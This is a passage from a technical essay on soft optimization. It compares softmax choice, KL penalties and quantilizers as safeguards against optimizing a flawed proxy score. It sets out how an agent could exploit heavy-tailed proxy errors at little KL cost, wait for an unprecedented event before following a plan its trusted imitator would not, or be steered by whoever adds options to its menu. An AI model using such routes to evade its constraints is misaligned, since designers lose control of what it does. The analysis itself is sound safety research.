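Another defense is that precision takes effort, so the agent accepts some mistakes to save effort. Suppose choosing evenly between the two options takes no effort, and the effort of choosing any other way equals the KL divergence from an even choice. After subtracting effort, softmax yields 0.62, while always taking the better option yields 0.31. This may describe a tired person well, but it is a weak defense of a computer program that has already calculated both scores, since picking the larger one takes almost no further effort.

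### Telling the explanations apart

Choices between menus can provide evidence about whether an agent has varying tastes or makes errors, which choices within a menu can't distinguish. Suppose a menu contains only an option worth 1. An agent with varying tastes should welcome adding an option worth 0, because this raises its average utility from 1 to 1.31. An agent that knows it makes errors should be willing to give up as much as 0.27 in utility to keep the worse option off the menu.

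*Recursive Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2012) studies two rules that match softmax in one-off decisions but treat larger menus differently. One has a preference for flexibility, while the other is "error-averse" and penalizes the addition of undesirable options. *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) introduces a parameter that covers a range of attitudes to larger menus. Fudenberg and Strzalecki explain that in the standard model, each added option is another chance of a good draw of the noise and has no downside. Models of limited attention, the effort of deciding, or errors in carrying out a choice suggest that an agent may dislike some additions.

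This test can't always distinguish changing tastes from a liking for randomness. If the agent gets a benefit from randomizing equal to β times the entropy of its choices, −Σ π(a) ln π(a), it also values the two-option menu at 1.31. Offering it a coin toss may help. An agent that knows what it wants at that moment has no reason to pay for one, but 29% of the subjects in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment chose to toss a costly coin. Fudenberg and colleagues also cite work by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, whose subjects deliberately made different choices from two copies of the same menu at the same time, which changes of taste between occasions can't explain.

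We can often inspect the source of an artificial agent's noise. A standard way for a program to sample from softmax is to add Gumbel noise to each option's score and pick the option with the highest total. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) surveys the uses of this method in machine learning, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies it to language models. A program could instead calculate the softmax probabilities and draw from them directly, which gives the same choice frequencies. It would be strange to conclude from this difference that the first program has changing tastes and the second makes mistakes.

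Noise from a random number generator also doesn't serve someone else's changing tastes. Suppose a program decides how the commuter travels each morning, and sends her by bicycle on a random 73% of days. It matches how often she would choose each option, but it goes against her wishes on 39% of days because its noise is independent of the weather and how tired she is. Always sending her by bicycle would do so on only 27% of days. Therefore, if U is the true utility function, apart from variation that the agent can't observe, softmax with generated noise is dominated in expected utility whenever it might take an inferior action. Its defenders need to show that U is only a proxy, or that the randomness is valuable in itself.

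## Whether a KL penalty expresses preferences over outcomes or over policies

A KL penalty depends on the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions, so it expresses a preference over policies, and no utility function over outcomes alone can reproduce it. A designer can defend a softmax chooser on the grounds that no policy does better on the penalized objective. This answers the charge of dominance only if the penalty measures something the designer has reason to care about, such as doubt about the score or the effort of choosing.

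### The objective and its maximum

A KL-penalized agent chooses π to maximize

Σ π(a) · U(a) − β · KL(π, γ), where KL(π, γ) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/γ(a))

With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat, so β is the price in points of one nat.

To find the best policy, let p be the softmax distribution, γ(a) · exp(U(a)/β)/Z, where Z is the sum of γ(a) · exp(U(a)/β) over all actions. Taking logarithms gives U(a) = β ln(p(a)/γ(a)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

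β ln Z − β · KL(π, p)

A policy's shortfall from the maximum, β ln Z, is β times its KL divergence from softmax. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so softmax is the only policy that reaches the maximum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result this way, while *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting the objective's derivatives to zero. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) extends the shortfall formula to a series of decisions, where the shortfall is β times the expected sum of the divergences at each step.

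For the 100 actions with β = 10, the values are as follows.

| Policy | Average proxy score | KL from γ (nats) | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 50.5 | 0 | 50.5 |
| Always take action 100 | 100 | 4.61 | 53.9 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 95.5 | 2.30 | 72.5 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 90.5 | 1.61 | 74.4 |
| Softmax choice | 90.5 | 1.30 | 77.5 |

The 0.2-quantilizer has the best penalized score of any quantilizer here. Softmax matches its average proxy score with a smaller departure from γ.

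### Why no utility over outcomes fits

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) states that expected utility is linear in the agent's probabilities, while the penalized objective is nonlinear and its best policy is inherently random.

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between actions 99 and 100. Its average score is 99.5 and its KL divergence from γ is ln 50, so its penalized score is 60.4. Always taking action 100 gives 53.9, and always taking action 99 gives 52.9. The agent therefore strictly prefers tossing the coin to always taking either action, and would give up as much as 6.4 points to toss it rather than always take action 100.

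The agent's preferences violate the independence axiom. The agent prefers always taking action 100 to always taking action 99. Under the axiom, mixing each policy half and half with "always take action 100" should preserve that order. But the first mixture is the same policy as before, so it is still worth 53.9, while the second is worth 60.4.

The agent values its own randomness more than randomness in the world. Suppose action 98 now produces the result of action 99 or action 100 with equal probability. Always taking action 98 has an expected score of 99.5 and a penalized score of 53.4. If the agent instead chooses between actions 99 and 100 with equal probability, its penalized score is 6.9 points higher. Both policies make the two results equally likely, so a utility function over outcomes has to give them the same value.

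Including the penalty in the reward makes the objective look like ordinary expected utility, but the reward then depends on the policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) writes this reward as U(a) − β ln(π(a)/γ(a)). At the softmax probabilities, every action has a reward of 77.5, so an agent that took those rewards as fixed would be indifferent between following the softmax policy and always taking action 100. If it always took action 100, the reward for that action would fall to 53.9.

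### A preference over the agent's own policy

The simplest reading is that the agent, or its designer, cares about the probabilities themselves. Softmax is then the best policy by definition. A maximizer of U always takes action 100, and it scores 23.5 points less than softmax after the KL penalty is subtracted. On U alone, it scores 9.5 points more.

Ortega and Lee point out that for any policy, one can construct an objective that makes it optimal, so this reading needs an independent reason to value the probabilities.

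An agent that maximizes reward alone ends up producing only the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues argue that we wouldn't want this from a language model even if the reward perfectly captured human preferences, because a language model should produce a range of outputs and indicate how uncertain it is.

This is a good reason to value variety, but variety over many requests is itself an outcome. Someone who wants varied answers to 100 requests could assign a value to each possible list of 100 answers. A fixed schedule that used each answer about as often as softmax does would provide the same variety without randomness. The KL penalty also applies to a single request, where nobody sees any variety.

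Like the maximin agent, an agent with this preference must stick to the action it draws. Taking action 91 for certain has a penalized score of only 44.9, so after drawing that action, the agent would sacrifice up to 32 points to draw again.

### An update of the base distribution

Korbak and colleagues prefer to read the penalty as Bayesian inference, with γ as the prior and the score as evidence. In the example, suppose action a is satisfactory with probability exp((U(a) − 100)/β). With β = 10, this is 100% for action 100, 37% for action 90 and 0.7% for action 50. If an action drawn from γ turns out to be satisfactory, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it was action a is proportional to γ(a) · exp(U(a)/β), which is softmax.

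The constant β determines how strongly the score counts as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty produces a modest update, while a weak one amounts to treating the evidence as close to certain. The 0.1-quantilizer also updates, but on the simpler evidence that the action was in the top tenth.

This use of Bayes' rule treats the score as evidence about which action a person took, whereas shrinkage uses the score to estimate an action's true value. The update therefore doesn't correct for hidden harms that make the proxy overstate that value.

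It also doesn't explain why an agent should act by sampling from the posterior. In the example, the softmax chooser's action is satisfactory 52% of the time, whereas action 100 always is. An agent that wants a satisfactory result should take action 100, so by that standard the maximizer dominates. The reading works better when the designer wants a model of satisfactory human behavior. The right output is then the whole distribution, and a program that always produced action 100 would be an inaccurate model.

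Korbak and colleagues support their reading by comparing training methods. Reward maximization without a penalty makes a language model's output degenerate. Another method, which brings the model close to a target distribution but isn't equivalent to reward maximization, does about as well as KL-penalized training. They conclude that matching a distribution explains the penalty's success. This seems plausible, but it concerns what makes a good text generator and doesn't show that sampling is a good way to make decisions. They also admit that the Bayesian view currently offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

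### Insurance against a perturbed score

A third reading, which Ortega and Lee develop, treats the penalty as caution about U, using the same kind of imaginary adversary as the perturbed-utility defense of softmax. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which costs a given penalty protects against. For a KL penalty, they are the hidden costs that satisfy

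Σ γ(a) · exp(c(a)/β) ≤ 1

The derivation of softmax, with c in place of U, implies that Σ π(a) · c(a) − β · KL(π, γ) is at most β times the logarithm of this sum. If the sum is at most 1, its logarithm is at most zero, so the agent's expected hidden cost can't exceed its KL penalty. Its penalized score is therefore a lower bound on its expected true value.

The worst such cost for a policy is β ln(π(a)/γ(a)). For the softmax chooser with β = 10, this cost subtracts 22.5 points from action 100 and adds 76.5 to action 1, so every action is worth 77.5. Softmax is the only policy that guarantees at least 77.5. No policy can dominate it across these costs, because a dominating policy would have to guarantee at least as much.

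Neither the maximizer nor softmax dominates the other here. With no hidden costs, the maximizer gets 100 and softmax gets 90.5. But the condition also allows action 100 to have a hidden cost of 40 if every other action has a hidden benefit of 7.8, and then the maximizer gets 60 and softmax gets 93.7.

Eysenbach and Levine showed in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) that rewarding an agent for the entropy of its choices protects it against some changes in the reward. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka used convex duality in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) to extend the result to other convex penalties. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021), Derman, Geist and Mannor instead started with a set of possible rewards and derived the penalty that protects against them.

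Brekelmans and colleagues explain why, in the entropy version, the adversary's worst choice never lowers a reward and stronger regularization can seem to make the agent less robust. The entropy version's condition leaves out γ, requiring that Σ exp(c(a)/β) ≤ 1. With 100 actions and no hidden costs, the sum is 100, so the set of possible rewards excludes the one the agent was given. Putting γ back into the condition removes both problems. With a uniform γ, the best policy stays the same, but its value in the example drops from 123.5, which is more than any action scores, to 77.5.

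Eysenbach and Levine's *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of possible rewards, the policy with the best worst case solves some entropy-regularized problem. But the proof uses the logarithm of that policy as the reward, so one has to solve the worst-case problem first. The existence of a matching worst-case problem is therefore weak evidence for any particular penalty. The designer still has to check whether the costs in that worst-case problem resemble the errors they fear.

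For a KL penalty, the set of allowed cost functions is restrictive. The average hidden cost under γ can't be positive, so the proxy can't overstate value on average. If hidden benefits are impossible, the hidden cost must be zero everywhere. Even with unlimited benefits elsewhere, no action can have a hidden cost above β ln(1/γ(a)), whereas the quantilizer's assumption allows any action a cost of k/γ(a).

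| Probability of the action under γ | Highest hidden cost, KL penalty with β = 10 | Highest hidden cost, quantilizer with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 46 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 138 | 1,000,000 |

A KL penalty thus suits a designer who thinks the worst possible harm grows only as the logarithm of an action's rarity. Under the quantilizer's assumption with k = 1, the softmax chooser guarantees 90.5 − 9.5 = 81.0, and changing β hardly raises this. The 0.14-quantilizer guarantees more, 86.36.

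### A price on information processing

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) interpret the KL penalty as the cost of thinking. In their example, an antelope that considered every escape route from a predator would be eaten before it finished. They assume that the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities depends only on the probability of what remains, adds up over successive steps, and rises as that probability falls. Only a cost proportional to −ln of that probability satisfies all three assumptions.

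The expected penalty for moving from γ to a policy π is β times the KL divergence between them. With β = 10, narrowing 100 equally likely actions to ten incurs a penalty of 23 points. Narrowing those ten to one adds another 23, for the same total of 46 as choosing one of the 100 directly.

If choosing really takes this much effort, a maximizer that ignores the effort ends up with 53.9 points and softmax with 77.5. This is consistent with maximizing expected utility, since an agent that counts the effort of choosing as part of its utility would also choose by softmax. The earlier proof that randomizing can't help doesn't apply because it assumes that finding the best action takes no effort.

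Ortega and Lee add that the agent isn't supposed to reason about these costs itself. It tries to maximize ordinary expected utility but runs out of resources, and only an outside observer sees it as maximizing the penalized score. On this account, the randomness is a limitation of the agent, and we don't need a special preference to explain it.

Whether the logarithmic KL penalty matches the actual burden of search depends on how the agent searches. The agent can sample from softmax by drawing actions from γ and accepting each with the probability of being satisfactory in the earlier example. This takes 9.5 draws on average. If each score check deducts half a point, the agent loses 4.8 points to search, compared with a KL penalty of 13.0, and nets 85.7.

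The agent could do better by drawing until it finds one of the top ten actions. That takes ten draws on average, and at half a point per draw it loses 5 points, for a net score of 90.5. No other stopping rule does better with this deduction. This rule is equally likely to choose each of the top ten actions, so it is a 0.1-quantilizer. If each score checked really does deduct a fixed number of points, the best search is therefore a quantilizer, and softmax is dominated in expected net score. Anyone defending softmax as a way to save effort needs evidence that the agent's actual effort follows the logarithmic formula.

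### KL, chi-squared and density-ratio limits

Designers also use KL divergence as a limit, requiring the agent to stay within some distance of γ. As a limit, it is weak against rare actions. Suppose γ gives some action a probability of one in a million, and the agent raises this to 1%, scaling down all the others in proportion. The KL divergence is

0.01 · ln(10,000) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

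With β = 10, the penalty for this change is 0.8 points. If the action scores 100 points more than the agent's average, the change adds 1 point to the agent's expected score, so it is worth making. The action is then 10,000 times as likely as before, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer can't make any action more than ten times as likely.

The chi-squared divergence is between the KL divergence and the density-ratio cap in its sensitivity to large ratios. All three measures use the ratio π(a)/γ(a). KL averages its logarithm over the agent's choices, chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, and the cap limits its maximum. A policy that obeys a cap of 1/q therefore has a KL divergence of at most ln(1/q) and a chi-squared divergence of at most 1/q − 1. A bound on the KL divergence doesn't imply a cap, because a huge ratio on one rare action hardly changes an average of logarithms.

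In the next table, each limit is just loose enough to allow a 0.1-quantilizer that uses exactly the top tenth of γ.

| Measure | Limit | Value when the one-in-a-million action rises to 1% | Highest probability the limit allows that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.30 nats | 0.08 nats | 20% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | 100 | 0.3% |
| Density ratio | 10 | 10,000 | 0.001% |

Measured by KL divergence, the 0.1-quantilizer is 28 times as far from γ as the policy that takes the rare action 1% of the time. Measured by the density ratio, that policy is 1,000 times as far from γ as the quantilizer. If the rare action has a hidden harm of 1,000,000, which k = 1 allows, the expected loss is 1 under γ, 10,000 under the 1% policy, and at most 10 under the quantilizer.

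Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend chi-squared over KL for this reason. Like Liu and colleagues, they assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under a base policy. For any policy that takes only actions the base policy might take, they prove that the true reward improves on the base policy's by at least

(m − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

Here m is the improvement in the proxy score, and both improvements are in standard deviations under the base policy. With r = 0.9, the 0.14-quantilizer improves on γ by at least 0.45 standard deviations, slightly below the 0.48 that Liu and colleagues' later formula gives for the same policy. Softmax with β = 10 improves by at least 0.57, so its guarantee is higher than the quantilizer's under this assumption, though lower under Taylor's.

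The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues is useful only when it is positive. Laidlaw and colleagues show that guaranteeing any improvement is difficult in general, but a designer can avoid policies for which the bound is negative. They also measure the divergence between the situations and actions that two policies lead to, because small changes in individual actions can add up to very different results. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy can leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

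Some other measures are worse than KL. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* examines total variation distance, which measures how much probability the agent moves from some actions to others. Under a limit on this distance, only the actions with the highest expected score become more likely. In the example, an agent allowed to move 10% of the probability would take action 100 with probability 11% and never take actions 1 to 10. It could also move the 10% to an action that γ never takes, which any finite limit on KL, chi-squared or the density ratio would prevent.

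### Heavy-tailed errors

KL constrains rare actions only weakly, and Kwa and colleagues show how an agent can exploit this when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. They prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under γ, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected score while its KL divergence from γ is arbitrarily close to zero.

The construction gives a little extra probability to extremely high scores. Suppose an action's error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under γ, for any t above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur one time in a million and average 2,000. Raising their total probability to 1% adds about 20 points to the expected score and, as before, gives a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. If the agent instead chooses an action with an error above a million once in 100,000 choices, it gains the same 20 points with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. It behaves as γ does the other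 99.999% of the time, so its expected true value is about the same as γ's unless the actions with extreme errors are extremely good or bad.

The agent can gain more for less KL by making the errors more extreme, so the penalized objective has no maximum at any β. This can't happen if the scores are light-tailed. For example, if they exceed t with probability e^(−t), raising their mean from 1 to 21 takes at least 17 nats of KL.

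The 0.1-quantilizer is much less vulnerable. If errors exceed t with probability 1/t², the worst tenth average 6.3, so no policy within the quantilizer's density-ratio cap can have a higher expected error. The KL-limited agent reached about 22 with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. In general, the cap limits the expected error whenever the error's average size under γ is finite, while a chi-squared limit also requires finite variance. The cap doesn't guarantee good choices, though, because sufficiently heavy-tailed errors still bring the quantilizer's expected true value back to γ's average as q approaches zero.

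A KL-penalized agent's expected true value grows without limit as β approaches zero if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence often fails in practice, although the reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

They also caution that other policies have high penalized scores too, so an agent in training might not find the harmful ones. Limiting the score of each action prevents the problem because no error can be extreme. Limiting only how much the agent's average score counts doesn't help, because once a higher average brings almost no further benefit, the agent does best by reducing its KL divergence, and it can keep the high average by exploiting rarer and larger errors.

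### A penalty toward an imitator

When γ is a learned imitation of a trusted person, an agent can have a small KL divergence from the imitator but a large one from the person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* gives a simple proof. Suppose the person never takes some action, the imitator takes it 1% of the time, and the agent copies the imitator. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the person's divergence from the imitator is 0.01 nats, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite. Training an imitator to predict the person ensures only that the person's divergence from the imitator is small, while safety depends on the agent's divergence from the person.

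The paper's main theorem explains why more data may not solve this. The theorem applies to an ideal Bayesian imitator that averages over every computable model of the person, giving more weight to models with shorter programs. For each model, another behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then switches to a plan with a nearly maximal score. If describing the event and the plan takes D extra bits, the second model has at least 2^(−D) times the weight of the first. Both models predict everything before the event equally well, so earlier data can't change that ratio.

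The imitator therefore gives the plan a probability of at least about 2^(−D) once the event occurs, or about one in a million when D = 20. If an agent waits for the event and then always follows the plan, its total KL divergence from the imitator is at most about 14 nats, however long it goes on acting. At β = 10, the total penalty is at most about 139 points. If the plan gains 1 point at every later step, the gains offset the penalty within about 139 steps, even if the person would never have followed the plan.

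As data accumulates, the simplest unprecedented events occur, and the agent has to wait for events that take longer to describe. But the paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so a KL limit that keeps the agent from exploiting such events can loosen only extremely slowly.

The ideal imitator can't be computed, and the theorem shows only that such policies exist, not that a real agent would find them. It also assumes that plans with nearly maximal scores are dangerous and have short descriptions. Still, it shows a weakness of the KL penalty that a density-ratio cap doesn't share. A 0.1-quantilizer that chose among whole courses of action would follow a one-in-a-million plan at most once in 100,000 times, however much the plan gained at each step. That is still more often than the person would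 follow it, so the quantilizer needs a pessimistic imitator too.

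## How the choice depends on the menu and the base distribution

Adding a bad option to the menu can make a quantilizer more likely to choose an option it previously avoided. No fixed or randomly varying utility function can explain this change. If the base distribution γ gives every listed option equal weight, whoever writes the menu can use this effect to steer the agent. If γ instead reflects how trusted people behave, most of the problem disappears, but the agent's choices then depend on γ as well as on U.

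### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

For an agent that doesn't randomize, independence of irrelevant alternatives means that if it picks an option from a menu, it still picks that option when other options are removed. A diner who orders soup when the choices are soup, salad and fish should still order soup when the fish has run out. A maximizer with a fixed utility function satisfies this condition, ties aside, because removing other options doesn't change the fact that its choice has the highest utility.

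Luce's version keeps the ratio of two options' probabilities the same on every menu that contains both. A new option therefore takes probability from all the old ones in proportion and can't make any of them more likely, so Luce's condition implies regularity.

A quantilizer can violate both conditions with only three options. Let q = 0.5, let γ be uniform, and let A score higher than B.

1. On the menu {A, B}, each option has probability 1/2 under γ. A fills the whole top half, so the agent always takes A.
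2. Add an option C that scores lower than B. Each option now has probability 1/3 under γ.
3. A fills only 1/3 of the required 1/2, and B supplies the remaining 1/6. Dividing by q gives A a probability of 2/3 and B a probability of 1/3.

The agent never takes C, but adding it raises the probability of B from 0 to 1/3. No random utility model can fit both menus, because it would have to rank A above B with probability 1 to fit the first and rank B first with probability 1/3 to fit the second.

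### Copies and junk options

Softmax satisfies Luce's condition when γ is uniform, but the condition has a well-known problem, which Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. In the example, as Blavatskyy (2023) recounts it, a commuter can travel by car or by blue bus, and then an essentially identical red bus becomes available. The red bus should halve the probability that the commuter takes the blue bus and leave the probability of taking the car unchanged.

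Suppose the car and the blue bus have equal scores. Softmax with a uniform γ chooses each with probability 1/2. Adding a red bus that differs from the blue one only in color reduces the car's probability to 1/3, because softmax now splits its choices equally among three vehicles. It would be more sensible to keep the car at 1/2 and give each bus 1/4, but that would change the odds of car against blue bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates Luce's condition.

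Adding a second bus that differs only in color can also change how often a quantilizer with a uniform γ chooses to drive. If q = 0.5 and the car scores slightly higher than the buses, the agent always drives when there is one bus but takes a bus a third of the time when there are two, by the same arithmetic as with A, B and C.

The next table shows how additions to the menu of 100 actions change the average proxy score when γ is uniform over everything listed.

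| Addition to the menu | 0.1-quantilizer | Softmax, β = 10 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 | 90.5 | 100 |
| 100 options that score 0 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 100 |
| 900 options that score 0 | 50.5 | 90.1 | 100 |
| 900 copies of action 50 | 62.8 | 75.7 | 100 |
| Nine copies of action 100 | 99.9 | 94.9 | 100 |

With 900 worthless options added, the top tenth of the menu consists of all the original actions, so the quantilizer does no better than picking from the original menu at random. Worthless options barely affect softmax, because their low scores give them very little weight. It would take about 231,000 of them to halve its average, though large numbers of mediocre options lower it more.

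Suppose the agent is choosing among bids for a contract, and action 50 is a mediocre supplier's bid. The 0.1-quantilizer would normally never accept it. If the supplier submits the same bid 900 more times under different names, the agent accepts it half the time.

Copying a high-scoring action is also dangerous if the score is only a proxy. With nine extra copies of action 100, the quantilizer takes that action 92% of the time instead of 10%. Each label stays within the density-ratio cap, but the ten labels together have ten times the probability of one. If action 100 has a hidden cost of 100, the average hidden cost under γ rises from 1 to about 9.2, so the guarantee no longer holds for a designer who still assumes k = 1.

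One alternative is to draw from all the actions that score within, say, 10 points of the best, so that junk can't lower the cut-off. But this rule has no density-ratio cap. If action 100 scored 1,000, it would be the only action within 10 points of the best, and the agent would always take it.

### Basing γ on trusted behavior

A defender of quantilizers can reply that γ was never meant to be uniform over a list of options. If γ describes what trusted people do, painting half the buses red doesn't make people travel by bus more often. The red buses and the unpainted ones split the probability that taking the bus had before.

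If γ splits an action's probability among its copies, adding copies doesn't change the total probability that either soft optimizer chooses that action. In softmax, an action's weight is proportional to γ(a), so the weights of copies with the same score add up to the original's. In a quantilizer, the copies have the same total share of γ as the original and the same place in the ranking. The supplier who submits the same bid 901 times therefore gains nothing under such a γ.

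Junk also has little effect, because sensible people rarely choose it. Suppose the added options score lower than everything else and have total probability e under γ, while the original actions keep their relative probabilities. The original actions then have total probability 1 − e, so the top fraction q of the new menu is the top q/(1 − e) of the old one, provided this is at most 1. If the junk has a probability of 1%, a 0.1-quantilizer acts like a 0.101-quantilizer, and its average score falls from 95.5 to 95.45. The 900 worthless options did so much harm because a uniform γ gave them a total probability of 90%.

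The violation of regularity is smaller when people rarely choose C, but it doesn't vanish. If they choose C once in 1,000 decisions and otherwise split evenly between A and B, adding C raises the 0.5-quantilizer's probability of choosing B from 0 to 0.001.

Softmax can violate regularity when its γ follows people's behavior. Suppose people drive half the time and take the blue bus half the time, the bus scores 1, the car scores 0, and β = 1. Softmax drives 27% of the time. Now add a shabby bus that scores 0, and suppose people divide their bus trips evenly between the two. Softmax now drives 35% of the time, because half of the blue bus's share of γ has moved to a bus with a lower score. So a γ that handles identical copies sensibly can still violate regularity when the new option is a near-copy of lower quality.

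### When the menu carries information

The economist Amartya Sen argued that some apparent inconsistencies across menus are reasonable. In one of his examples, an acquaintance invites someone to tea, and the person would accept rather than go home, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Adding cocaine changes the choice between the other two options because the person learns something about the host from the offer.

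Trusted people respond to such information, so a γ based on their behavior can depend on it too. For example, a sensible buyer would trust a supplier's serious bid less if the supplier also submitted 900 hopeless ones, because the supplier may be trying to manipulate the process.

However, Sen's argument doesn't justify the agent's choice in the counterexample with A, B and C. Adding C doesn't change the scores of A and B or reveal anything about either, yet the agent starts taking B. Anyone who uses Sen's defense for a particular agent has to say what the extra option revealed, because otherwise any inconsistency could pass as a response to information.

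A better explanation for the original example is that the designer kept q fixed when the menu changed. Suppose the designer adds the 900 worthless options to the 100 actions and knows that they have no hidden costs. The upper bound on the average hidden cost under the new uniform γ then falls from 1 to 0.1. If the designer recalculates the policy with the best guarantee, q falls from 0.14 to 0.014, and the agent still draws from actions 87 to 100. Adding worthless options that the designer knows have no hidden costs therefore needn't change which actions the agent draws from, even under a uniform γ.

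But recalculating q doesn't always restore regularity. Suppose a new action scores 150, and any one of the 101 actions might have a hidden cost of 100. The policy with the best guarantee now draws evenly from the new action and actions 92 to 100, and guarantees 91.4. Actions 87 to 91 score less than that, so the policy drops them and divides their probability among the remaining actions. This raises the probability of action 100 from 1/14 to 1/10.

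No random utility model fits these choices, even though the agent follows the policy with the best worst case on each menu. A soft optimizer that violates regularity is therefore not necessarily dominated across true values. But the violation rules out changing tastes as the source of its randomness, so its defenders need another justification, such as guarding against hidden harms.

### Choosing γ

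The choice of γ is therefore as important as the choice of U. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. It also warns that performance seems to improve as the designer adjusts q, while the risk grows until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

A distribution that treats all physically possible actions alike is easy to specify but nearly useless. Almost no random sequence of motor commands would get a robot to make coffee, so a quantilizer using this distribution would need an extremely small q to succeed. If the distribution instead came from people who operate the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer would make coffee every time, as long as the score ranks successes above failures.

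A very accurate model of one person causes the opposite problem. If it assigns 99.9% probability to one action, a 0.1-quantilizer can do something else at most 1% of the time, however much better the alternatives score. One way to widen γ is to predict what the person would have done under slightly different conditions, for example if the options had been listed in another order or other ideas had come to mind first. This could produce a range of plans the person might reasonably have made. But some changes would make the plans worse. For example, if the person had felt a little warmer, they might have planned to go out without a jacket they actually need.

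The designer could also weight actions by how little they disturb the world, which avoids having to model people. The hard part is then choosing a measure of disturbance, because the guarantee is useful only if hidden harm is low on average under the resulting distribution.

Another possibility is Taylor's "targeted-impact" quantilization, which MIRI describes as requiring low impact only within a restricted domain. The agent might then gain much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm.

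A γ based on past behavior gives little or no probability to junk, but also to new options. Even a much better new option stays improbable until trusted people begin to choose it. *When to use quantilization* notes that the designer can't make an exception for such an option without losing the guarantee.

### Whether a quantilizer is a maximizer with limited output

Some critics claim that a quantilizer is, for practical purposes, a maximizer that can output only about log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits for a 0.1-quantilizer and 6.6 bits for a 0.01-quantilizer. If they are right, quantilizing adds nothing to the older idea of controlling an AI system by restricting its output.

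The argument assumes that strategies are drawn from γ by reading random bits as instructions, so a strategy with an n-bit description has a probability of roughly 2^(−n). Strategies in roughly the top 2^(−n) of γ then score at least as well as the best strategy with an n-bit description. A quantilizer with q = 2^(−n) therefore does at least as well as the n-bit maximizer, give or take a constant number of bits.

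In the other direction, the limited maximizer can use a fixed pseudorandom list of draws from γ and identify a strategy by its position on the list. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 corresponds to 10 bits, and about one entry in 1,024 falls in its top fraction. A maximizer with 13 bits can choose among 8,192 entries, so it will almost certainly find a strategy as good as one the quantilizer might draw. The chance that none of the entries is in the top fraction is 0.03%.

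This limited maximizer is best-of-N sampling with a list prepared in advance. On the original 100 actions with a uniform γ, the claimed equivalence with a quantilizer holds up well for proxy scores. A quantilizer with q = 1/16, which corresponds to 4 bits, has an average proxy score of 97.4. The best of 16 draws averages 94.6, and the best of 32, which uses one more bit, averages 97.4.

The quantilizer is safer than best-of-32. With k = 1, the quantilizer guarantees a true value of 81.4. Best-of-32 guarantees 69.9 if it makes new draws each time, because it takes action 100 with probability 27.5%, compared with 16% for the quantilizer. If best-of-32 uses a fixed list, it always takes the same action, and a hidden cost of 100 on that action would reduce its true value to zero or below.

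The bigger weakness in the argument is its assumption about γ. Suppose a disastrous plan has the highest score and a 20-bit description. A maximizer limited to plans with descriptions of at most 20 bits always follows it. If trusted people would follow the plan once in a trillion decisions, a quantilizer with q = 2^(−20) follows it at most about once in a million. Delegating to a maximizer, for example, is short to describe but may be very rare in human behavior.

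A designer could restore the equivalence by using shorter descriptions for actions that people take more often, with about log₂(1/γ(a)) bits for action a. But that code would contain γ, so the limit on output would be safe only because the designer had supplied a trusted distribution. The claim is right about how much optimization a quantilizer can do, but it doesn't show that a quantilizer is no safer than a maximizer with a short output.

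### What γ adds to the utility function

Two quantilizers with the same U and q can behave very differently. Suppose one has a uniform γ over the 100 actions, while the other has a γ that spreads 95% of the probability evenly over actions 1 to 50 and the other 5% evenly over actions 51 to 100. With q = 0.1, the first averages 95.5. The second takes one of actions 48 to 50 half the time and averages only 62.3. Two maximizers with the same U would both take action 100.

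We therefore can't predict what a quantilizer will do from its utility function alone. In softmax, the base distribution γ can be folded into the utility function on any one menu, but this doesn't work for a quantilizer across menus. It seems better to treat γ as a claim about where the proxy is reliable. Two designers with different base distributions may want the same things but disagree about which actions are safe, much as two Bayesians with the same utility function but different priors can disagree.

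One can test whether a soft optimizer depends on the menu by duplicating an option, adding some obviously bad ones, and seeing whether its choices change. If they change a lot, and the new options provide no information, the base distribution γ depends on how someone wrote the menu. When U is known to be the true utility function, the extra loss in expected utility has no justification. When U is a proxy, the designer has to fix γ before relying on the quantilizer's guarantee, because anyone who can add options to the menu can also change which actions the agent treats as ordinary.

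## Whether to quantilize each step or the whole course of action

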